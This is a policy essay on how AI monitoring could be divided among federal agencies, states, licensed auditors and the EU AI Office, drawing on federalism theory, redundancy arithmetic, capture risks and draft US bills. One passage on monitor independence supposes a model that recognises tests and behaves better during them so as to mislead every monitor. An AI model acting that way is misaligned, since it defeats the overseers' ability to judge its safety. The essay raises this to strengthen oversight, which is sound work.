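AI monitoring is new and still needs experiments. Nobody knows whether a 72-hour or a 15-day deadline leads companies to write more useful incident reports, or whether auditors paid by the companies will find anything serious. California, New York and Illinois have chosen different answers to some of these questions, and officials elsewhere could compare the results in a few years.

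A bill can produce information even if it fails. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that California's SB 1047 revealed what large companies really wanted. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had expressed support for government oversight in congressional hearings and publicity campaigns, but they opposed regulation of their frontier models once a state seemed likely to pass it.

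However, some government has to try a new policy first, and Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, questioned whether federalism encourages politicians to take that risk. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) describes her model as one in which politicians' rewards depend on how their policies perform relative to their neighbours'. A governor whose experiment fails may then look worse than one who tried nothing.

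Strumpf added a second reason for caution, that governments may wait to copy each other. In his model, each of two governments chooses between a familiar policy and an experimental one. If one government experiments, the other learns something about how well the policy would work at home. Neither government counts its neighbour's benefit when it decides, so together they usually experiment too little.

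Suppose a new reporting rule costs $1 million to set up and is equally likely to bring a state $4 million a year in benefits or cost it $4 million a year. A state that tries the rule expects to lose $1 million in the first year. It will keep the rule only if it worked, so it expects to gain $2 million in the second year, for a total gain of $1 million. A similar state that waits can copy the rule in the second year if it worked, which gives it an expected gain of $1.5 million. Each state therefore does better by waiting if the other goes first, but if both wait, neither learns whether the rule works.

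Strumpf found that a central government experiments more than local ones when the local governments are similar or numerous, because each is then more inclined to wait for others to experiment. Local governments may experiment more when there are several new policies to try, since each learns more by trying something its neighbour isn't trying. The three state AI laws look a little like the case with several policies, because New York added a power to write rules and Illinois added audits. But Strumpf assumed that a central government must use the same policy everywhere. A federal monitor could run one pilot in Ohio and another in Texas, and share the results with everyone.

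States do copy each other, sometimes evidently without waiting for a careful evaluation. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

States also don't seem to be holding back on AI legislation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association opposes many of these laws. But passing a law costs a state little compared with building a set of secret tests, so states may be eager to legislate and still wait for someone else to pay for the tests.

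California complicates the argument further, because Brandeis assumed a state's experiment would put only that state at risk. CCIA points out that legal risk in one state can spread across the country if developers can't avoid doing business there. This problem is much bigger for a bill like SB 1047, which might have delayed a model's release, than for a rule that only requires a report.

California's influence also makes its experiments harder to learn from. If a developer publishes a safety framework because of SB 53, people in Texas can read it as easily as people in California, and the developer will probably manage its models the same way in both places. Researchers therefore can't compare California with a state the law didn't affect. Experiments on local uses of AI are more informative. If one state requires hospitals to report errors by diagnostic software and its neighbour doesn't,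 researchers can compare hospitals in the two states.

### Protection against missed dangers

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He began with a flight that had a problem with its rudder. The pilot landed safely by making more use of other parts of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant.

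Landau thought public administrators were too eager to remove overlap in the name of economy. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post about defence purchasing, he warned that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected". He was especially critical of organisations that settle on one solution before they know what they are doing. AI testers are in much the same position of not knowing, since they have no agreed way to judge whether a model is safe.

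How much redundancy helps depends on how good the monitors are and how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a well-funded central monitor has an 80% chance of detecting it. The table uses invented probabilities to compare this monitor with some alternatives.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that someone detects the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One central monitor | 0.8 | 80% |
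| Three independent monitors with a 50% chance each | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |
| Three monitors with a 50% chance each that always fail together | 0.5 | 50% |
| Three independent monitors with a 20% chance each | 1 − 0.8³ | 48.8% |
| The central monitor and three independent ones with a 20% chance each | 1 − (0.2 × 0.8³) | 89.8% |

Three mediocre monitors can beat one good one because a danger goes unnoticed only if all three miss it. But if splitting the budget leaves each with only a 20% chance of catching it, three independent monitors together have about a 49% chance, compared with about 80% for the central monitor. Each would need about a 42% chance to match it. Because much of the cost of testing is fixed, a third of the budget could easily buy a much lower chance than that.

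Three weak state monitors are a poor replacement for a strong central one, but the last row shows that they are useful in addition to it, because they cut the chance of missing the danger from 20% to about 10%. A government would have to decide whether that improvement was worth the extra money, or whether the central monitor could achieve the same with that money.

The benefit of having several monitors depends on their independence, and AI monitors are unlikely to be fully independent. California, New York and Illinois all learn about a new model mainly from its developer. If the developer tests an earlier, weaker version and reports that the model is safe, all three state offices will read the same summary and probably believe it, however capable their staff. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables every backup.

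The same thing can happen when monitors run their own tests. They may hire the same contractors or use the same public questions, which the model may have seen in training. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could mislead every monitor in the same way.

Even a modest amount of shared failure removes the advantage of three monitors over one. Suppose that in a fraction c of cases the three monitors with a 50% chance either all detect the danger or all miss it, and that otherwise they work independently. Their combined chance of detecting it is

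0.5c + 0.875(1 − c).

This falls to 80% when c is 0.2. If the monitors succeed or fail together in more than a fifth of cases, the country would be better off with the single central monitor.

Landau's pilot landed without a duplicate rudder because other parts of the aircraft could do some of the rudder's work. Monitors would likewise back each other up best if they used different sources. A federal laboratory could test the model, one state could listen to employees, and another could study complaints and hospital records, so none of them would rely entirely on the developer's account. Britain's AI Security Institute already provides some of this backup for Americans, since it kept publishing when officials told CAISI to stop.

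Earlier work on redundancy took the behaviour of agencies as given, but Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, considered that agencies choose how hard to work and may disagree with the politicians who fund them. An agency that knows two others are checking the same model might check it less carefully. If each of the three independent monitors relaxed enough to lower its chance from 50% to 40%, their combined chance would be 78.4%, slightly worse than the central monitor's. Giving each monitor a distinct job would make it harder for any of them to assume that another had done the work.

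More monitors also raise more false alarms. If each of the three has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that a safe model is dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to another test, but far more if any one monitor can take the model off the market.

### Capture and chokepoints

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees, or another interest group, at the public's expense. Dean Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to capture. The year before, he and Alan Rozenshtein had urged Congress to displace state AI safety laws.

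Companies can capture a monitor without bribing anyone, because officials who meet the same company experts every week may gradually adopt their views, particularly when the experts know much more than they do. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, and CAISI and UK AISI also need the developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. Testers who expect to ask for access again soon have some reason to soften their findings.

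Ball worried more about other industries. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, which have some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics. He feared that a general regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where any of these groups could try to slow AI down. For example, they might demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thought legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, because the conflicts are political and an expert agency would let politicians avoid them.

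He also objected to treating regulation as a monopoly. He wrote that Americans usually think competition improves a service, but nearly everyone assumes that only one government body can supply regulation. He proposed competing private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee, which is very different from asking fifty states to regulate.

Ball's argument is weaker against a central monitor than against a central regulator. A body that only tests models and publishes the results can't require a lawyer to review a chatbot's contract, so lawyers would gain little from controlling it. But the monitor can still serve an interest group by skipping certain tests, choosing easy ones or delaying the release of bad results. Those failures are harder to notice than a bad rule, because outsiders don't know what the monitor decided not to examine.

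A central monitor can also fail if Congress neglects it. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on advanced chips. Both parties in Congress often supported the controls, but the agency lacked the money to enforce them properly and used outdated computer systems. One bad decision by Congress would be less likely to weaken several monitors with separate budgets, although each might have too little money to do much.

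Whether states are easier to capture depends on what the interest group wants. Just Security argues that federalism resists capture because some states will always be open to views that Washington rejects. But a single state may be an easier target than the federal government, since it has fewer experts and a large developer may matter more to its economy. State bank examiners have been lenient during local downturns, which suggests that concern for the local economy can weaken state oversight.

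Suppose an interest group has a 20% chance of capturing a central monitor and a 40% chance of capturing each of three state monitors, independently of the others. To keep a dangerous finding secret, it would have to capture all three states, which has only a 6.4% chance of happening. But if any one state could block a product for the whole country, the group would need to capture only one to block it, and its chance of capturing at least one is 78.4%. Having many authorities therefore protects the public well against suppressed information, but if each authority can stop a product, it also multiplies the chokepoints that Ball feared. His example of compulsory review by a licensed professional comes from a Nevada Senate bill.

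This is a good reason to let many governments collect and publish information, and to be more careful about how many can veto a model's release. But the numbers again depend on the governments acting independently. The same company can lobby in every state capital, and the same political party may control several of them.

Evidence from other fields does not show that local governments are generally easier to corrupt or weaken. Oates cites Raymond Fisman and Roberta Gatti, who compared countries and found less corruption where governments were more decentralised. But less corrupt countries may be more willing to decentralise, and officials can be too sympathetic to an industry without being corrupt.

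Oates also reviewed research on the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more responsibility for the environment. Critics of such changes feared a "race to the bottom", in which states would weaken their standards to attract business. None of the handful of studies found a decline in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control. This is less reassuring for AI. A factory pollutes the state that welcomes it, but a state that welcomed a careless AI developer would get the jobs and taxes while most of the people at risk lived elsewhere.

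### What several authorities cost developers

Developers have to pay staff and lawyers to answer each additional authority. CCIA's $600 billion estimate describes what preemption would do for the federal budget through 2035, rather than what companies spend on complying with state laws. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated it in November 2025 from two parts:

- *Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.* Wagener expected the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He assumed that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and that consistent rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying these percentages gives a 3% saving.
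- *Extra tax revenue, $561 billion.* Wagener took a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He then applied the government's usual share of GDP, 17.3%, to the extra output each year.

The second part is seriously flawed because Wagener attributed all of Penn Wharton's estimated effect of generative AI on the economy to preemption. His calculation therefore implies that AI would add nothing to GDP if the state laws remained. That is much more extreme than his assumption that consistent rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%. Applying the same 20% to the tax estimate would reduce it from $561 billion to about $112 billion, though the 20% is itself an assumption.

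Wagener's figures also changed a great deal within six months. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), he put the benefit at up to $269 billion. That paper used a different forecast of economic growth and a higher figure for workers' productivity that made the savings on contracts larger. By November the total had more than doubled, even though the estimated savings on contracts had fallen from $65 billion to $39 billion. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, noted that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

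The estimate also covers far more than the laws on frontier developers. In response to complaints about cost, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said that laws like SB 53 apply to only a few of the best-funded companies in the world. He accepted that following rules in several states has real costs, but called them a "rounding error" for such companies. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer, also called the costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies and complained that supporters of preemption don't try to estimate them.

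These replies are convincing for the three existing laws, because those laws require such similar reports, but they would be less convincing if every state had its own office and its own questions. Suppose each state cost a developer $1 million a year in staff and legal fees. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, where most of the duties begin, three states would cost $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue, and fifty would cost $50 million, or about 10%. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same fifty states would cost 0.1%.

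For the largest companies, the main problem may be staff time rather than money. The people who can explain how a company tested its model for biological weapons knowledge are often the same people who run those tests, and few others can replace them. If fifty state authorities each want a two-hour meeting with them after a release, they will spend 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, answering questions. Some of those questions might expose a mistake, but most would probably repeat what another state had already asked.

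Contradictory rules are a bigger burden than repeated ones. At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He also warned that inconsistent rules would be particularly expensive for small businesses and that some services might leave states with difficult rules. Those concerns are reasonable for laws on consumer products, but they apply much less to rules for frontier developers, which mostly exempt small companies.

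## Ways to share the costs without a single authority

Governments can share one set of tests without giving one authority all the power to act on the results. Sharing tests also spares developers from answering the same questions for each government. The table compares four arrangements. "The centre" means whoever runs the shared tests or licenses the auditors.

| Arrangement | Who pays for tests | Who sees the results | Who can act | If the centre fails |
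|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central testing, state enforcement | National taxpayers, or developers through fees | The tester and its government, and states if the law says so | States, under their own laws | States keep their powers but lack new evidence |
| A service run by states | Member states, or developers through fees | All the members | Each member, within its borders | Members can change the management or leave, but must then rebuild |
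| Government-licensed auditors | Developers | The auditor, the developer and the licensing agency; states perhaps in redacted form | Whoever the law names | Audits continue for a time, but nobody checks the auditors |
| A central regulator with exclusive authority | National taxpayers, or developers through fees | The regulator | Only the regulator | States have neither evidence nor authority |

The main American bills combine features of several rows. The European Union's treatment of general-purpose models comes closest to the fourth row. American states have no shared testing service for frontier AI, though their insurance regulators share other services. A $30 million testing service set up by ten states with a combined 150 million residents would cost 20 cents per resident and have about twice CAISI's funding this year. Developers would probably be more willing to show it their unreleased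 models if California were a member.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This three-year total is ten times CAISI's current annual appropriation.

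The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it close to a regulator, as Bullock explains. CAISI would have licensed independent auditors, written rules on their conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for their work. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for companies' published safety documents. Large developers would have hired a licensed auditor every six months. A company that broke the rules could have owed up to $1 million per violation per day.

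In exchange, for three years states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the end of that period unless Congress renewed them. CAISI might have spent the first year hiring people and writing rules, and the last year uncertain whether its role would continue. A state that had closed its own office in the meantime would have had to rebuild it.

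Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, the AFL-CIO and other organisations quickly challenged its preemption clause. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use the clause to attack state laws in court.

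### How much state law the draft would have displaced

Nearly everyone agreed that the clause would cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not on how much else it would cover.

Bullock thought it would reach much further. He expected courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule about chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock was nearly certain that the draft would displace Colorado's law on automated decisions and California's AB 2013, which makes developers describe their training data. He thought some child-safety laws might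 be at risk too.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he overlooked the word "model". The draft defines a model as the numerical weights that a developer produces by training. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model, and the draft expressly kept state laws on systems that companies have put into use. The reply gives the example of Idaho's chatbot law, which a company can obey with filters, age settings and a procedure for users in crisis, without retraining anything. The reply accepts that AB 2013 and some Californian privacy rules probably do regulate model development.

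The reply is more convincing about most chatbot laws. Many chatbot companies rent a model they can't retrain, so a workable state law has to let them comply in other ways. But Bullock was right that the clause went beyond the three frontier laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's own office said the clause would reach AB 2013 and parts of SB 942, a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Bullock was also more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass over the next three years, and a list of existing laws can't resolve that concern.

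For monitoring, the two readings lead to the same place. Under either one, the three states would have lost their reports on frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills so that different committees could consider them. The part on frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they introduced it on 23 July and that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

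The division separated the funding from the regulatory powers. H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI, would provide up to $20 million a year but no regulatory powers. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give those powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it authorises no money for that office and does not mention CAISI. Obernolte said in September that Congress might recombine the pieces for a vote in December.

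The bill has three tiers of duties, and each tier adds to the one before.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of internal risks |
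| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor, with a report at least every six months |

The federal bill counts spending, so it would include well-funded companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which the state laws' reporting penalties don't cover. The federal penalties for failing to report would apply to every frontier developer. The bill also defines incidents more broadly than the states do. A company would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control over a model, even if nobody had been hurt.

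A state attorney general could also opt in to receive the incident reports, the summaries of internal risks and the auditors' findings, and could sue a company for breaking the federal rules. This would be a good deal for Vermont, which now receives none of these reports and would pay only for people to read them.

#### What section 9(b) would take away

Section 9(b) would put a federal ceiling on state rules about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It bars only "new" obligations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their laws on child protection, AI use and their own AI purchases. California's whistleblower rules would probably also survive, because the clause covers what a developer discloses rather than what its employees do.

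This is much closer to the narrow preemption that Bullock had recommended in 2025. He called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in comments that Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected in *What They're Saying*. The ban on state laws is narrower than in the June draft, but it is permanent now that the three-year limit has been removed.

The federal replacement would also arrive late. Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would normally take effect as soon as the bill became law. Suppose that happened on 1 March 2027:

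- States could no longer enforce their incident-reporting rules from that day.
- The Under Secretary would have until 28 August 2027 to set up the federal reporting system.
- Companies would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their federal safety frameworks.
- If the first auditor with room for a client got its licence on 1 September 2027, the largest companies would have until 1 September 2028 to hire one. The first report might come as late as March 2029.

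The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their replacements are ready. Developers would have to duplicate some paperwork for a year or two, but this would avoid months in which no government had a right to be told about an incident.

Two other details could hurt the states. The part of section 9 on incidents covers any incident "involving an AI model", not only those involving frontier models. A state might then be unable to make a small company report the theft of a specialised biology model, even though the federal duty would not cover that company. The states' right to opt in also depends on rules that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, the states could be left without reports and unable to sue under the bill, because only states that have opted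 in can do so.

### The November plan for a floor

Trahan published her outline for a floor on 19 November but had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

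The present bill expires with this Congress in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. When Bullock wrote in 2025, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and will need four Republicans to do so, and President Trump could still veto the bill.

A federal floor might displace more state law than its name suggests. If the federal definition of an incident stayed as broad as it was in July, the incident rules in all three states would be weaker than the federal ones and would probably give way. California's 15-day deadline, for example, would give way to a federal deadline of 72 hours. The states could then write stricter rules, which is why companies dislike a floor. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised the July bill for its "clear, uniform" standards, according to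 Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and a floor would give up some of that uniformity.

The federal floor has one clear advantage for sharing costs: a state that trusted the federal reports could close its own office and save the money, and could still pass a stronger law without waiting for Congress if it stopped trusting them.

### What auditors can save a state

When licensed auditors check a company, the company pays most of the cost. AB 1405, a 2025 Californian bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have a state agency keep a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol and pay a fee before carrying out any audit required by state law, and the public could report their misconduct. A register like this is cheap to run because the state doesn't have to assess how good each auditor is.

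SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have given the state a larger role. In an early version of the bill, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and products, based on each organisation's plan for doing so. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but people injured by a product that should not have been certified might have found it harder to win compensation.

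Like SB 813, the FRONTIER Act would have a government approve each auditor's methods, but it would protect auditors from lawsuits, whereas SB 813 would protect developers. An injured person could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it. The main check on auditors would be the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model the auditor approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. Auditors would therefore have good reason to recommend every precaution they could think of. That may be better than leniency, but companies could miss the important warning among the others.

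The licence works only if someone can catch bad audits. Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $4 million by being lenient, but would lose a licence worth $20 million if the government found out. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. To catch weak tests at that rate, the government would have to repeat some of them, so it would need its own biologists, hackers and secret test questions. It could test far fewer models than the auditors do, but it would still bear much of the fixed cost of a laboratory.

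Having every state carry that cost would be wasteful, so a single national licensing body makes more sense, provided states can see its results. The Foundation for American Innovation likes the FRONTIER Act partly because it uses private specialists' expertise and leaves the Commerce Department to set the licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. The department would need its own experts to do either job well.

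Auditors can save a state from building tests and reading thousands of internal documents, but they can't decide how much risk its residents should accept, and someone in the state still has to understand the reports. An auditor is also less independent if it relies on two or three very large clients, even if it is licensed.

### The European division of work

In the EU, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a developer deals with one supervisor for its model instead of 27. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with those models, such as hiring software or medical devices.

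The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, although many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and other subjects.

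If a national authority can't finish investigating a product because it lacks information about the model inside, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Providers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An independent scientific panel can also formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

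The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave more of the oversight work to the AI Office. The office now leads oversight of many products that run on a model from the same company, such as a developer's own chatbot, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still handle some exceptions, including many products already covered by EU safety laws. The change saves work because the people who have studied a model can examine the chatbot without first explaining the model to 27 authorities. However, a national authority worried about that chatbot now depends more on the AI Office.

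### A dangerous result and no response

Suppose a central tester finds that a model already on sale can break into a common type of hospital network with little help from its user. The tester tells the national government, which does nothing. Minnesota has hospitals that use this type of network, an attorney general, and a few officials who understand AI.

With *central testing and state enforcement*, Minnesota could act on the finding but might never hear of it, because CAISI has no general duty to tell states what it finds. If the law required CAISI to share the result, Minnesota could warn its hospitals the same day and stop its own agencies from using the model. If the company had advertised the model as safe, the attorney general could ask for its test records and perhaps sue under consumer protection law. H.R. 9363's limit on states' use of what developers tell CAISI could make the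 last step harder.

With *a service run by states*, Minnesota, as a member, would see the result, and federal inaction would not stop it from acting. The service could have run this test without anyone's permission because the model was already on sale. It might have missed the same danger in an unreleased model if the developer had refused access. Members would need a rule letting one state act on a result when the others preferred to wait.

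Under the FRONTIER Act, a *licensed auditor* who concluded that the danger was imminent and catastrophic would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. If that conclusion overturned an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would also have seven days to send a further report to the Under Secretary and the company. Minnesota could receive that report too if it had opted in, though the bill does not make clear whether it would get the full version. The commerce secretary "may" then issue an emergency order, but doesn't have to.

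Minnesota could sue if the company had broken its own safety framework, lied in a report or missed a deadline. The state might have no case under the bill if the company honestly answered that it would ignore the auditor's advice, unless the Under Secretary had written rules requiring the correction. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause Minnesota's. If federal lawyers then settled for a small penalty, Minnesota might not be able to continue its suit.

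With *a central regulator that has exclusive authority*, Minnesota would get only published information from the regulator and could do little about the model itself. The state could still tell hospitals to repair their networks if it heard about the danger from an employee, a journalist or Britain's AISI. A national authority in the EU would be somewhat better off because it could make a formal request and the scientific panel could raise an alert, but the AI Office would still decide what happened to the model.

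### Developer fees

Fees can keep a monitor running when a legislature won't fund it. But the fees under the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering large developers, not the cost of licensing auditors, reading incident reports or repeating tests.

A wider fee would be small for the companies paying it. Five developers that only just qualified as very large would together spend about $16.7 billion a year on AI, and a $100 million monitoring budget would be 0.6% of that. The fee should depend on size, since an equal charge would burden the smallest company most. The law could set the total and make payment compulsory, so that developers couldn't use their payments as leverage over the monitor.

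Fees could make a state-run service practical. New York and Illinois could put part of the fees they already charge towards shared tests, if their legislatures changed the laws to allow it. Fees can't make the monitor independent of the government, though, because officials could collect the money and still order the monitor to keep quiet.

### Confidential sharing

Every office that holds a sensitive report could leak it. If each attorney general's office had a 1% chance of doing so, sending a full report to all fifty would carry about a 40% chance of a leak, compared with about 10% for sending it to ten.

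Under a sensible rule, every state would get a short warning at once, but only states with secure storage and a legal reason to ask would get the full result. The FRONTIER Act exempts auditors' reports from the federal freedom of information law but doesn't mention state public records laws. A developer might reasonably worry that a newspaper could obtain a report through one state even though the federal government had kept it secret. Congress could fix that by extending the exemption to states' copies, as long as states could still use them in enforcement.

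### Guaranteed publication

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act come with some useful disclosure requirements. The commerce secretary would have to send Congress each order within three days and publish every final order, with redactions where necessary. But the secretary could decide not to act on an auditor's warning without publicly explaining why.

Congress could require the secretary to act within a set time of receiving the warning, such as 14 days, by either issuing an order or giving Congress and the participating states written reasons for not issuing one. It could also require the testing body to publish, within a month of each test, which model it examined, which dangers it tested for, and broadly what it found. A named official could withhold details that would help an attacker, but would have to disclose publicly that they had done so. A state could ask a court to enforce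 these deadlines.

Congress could also preempt state reporting laws only while the federal government kept its reporting system open, kept its auditors licensed and shared its results with the states. If it stopped, the state laws would come back into force. California would have to keep a few people who could restart its office, but this would cost less than running a full programme in case the federal government failed. A government that wanted to avoid bad results could still order fewer tests, so the law would also need to set a minimum number of tests.
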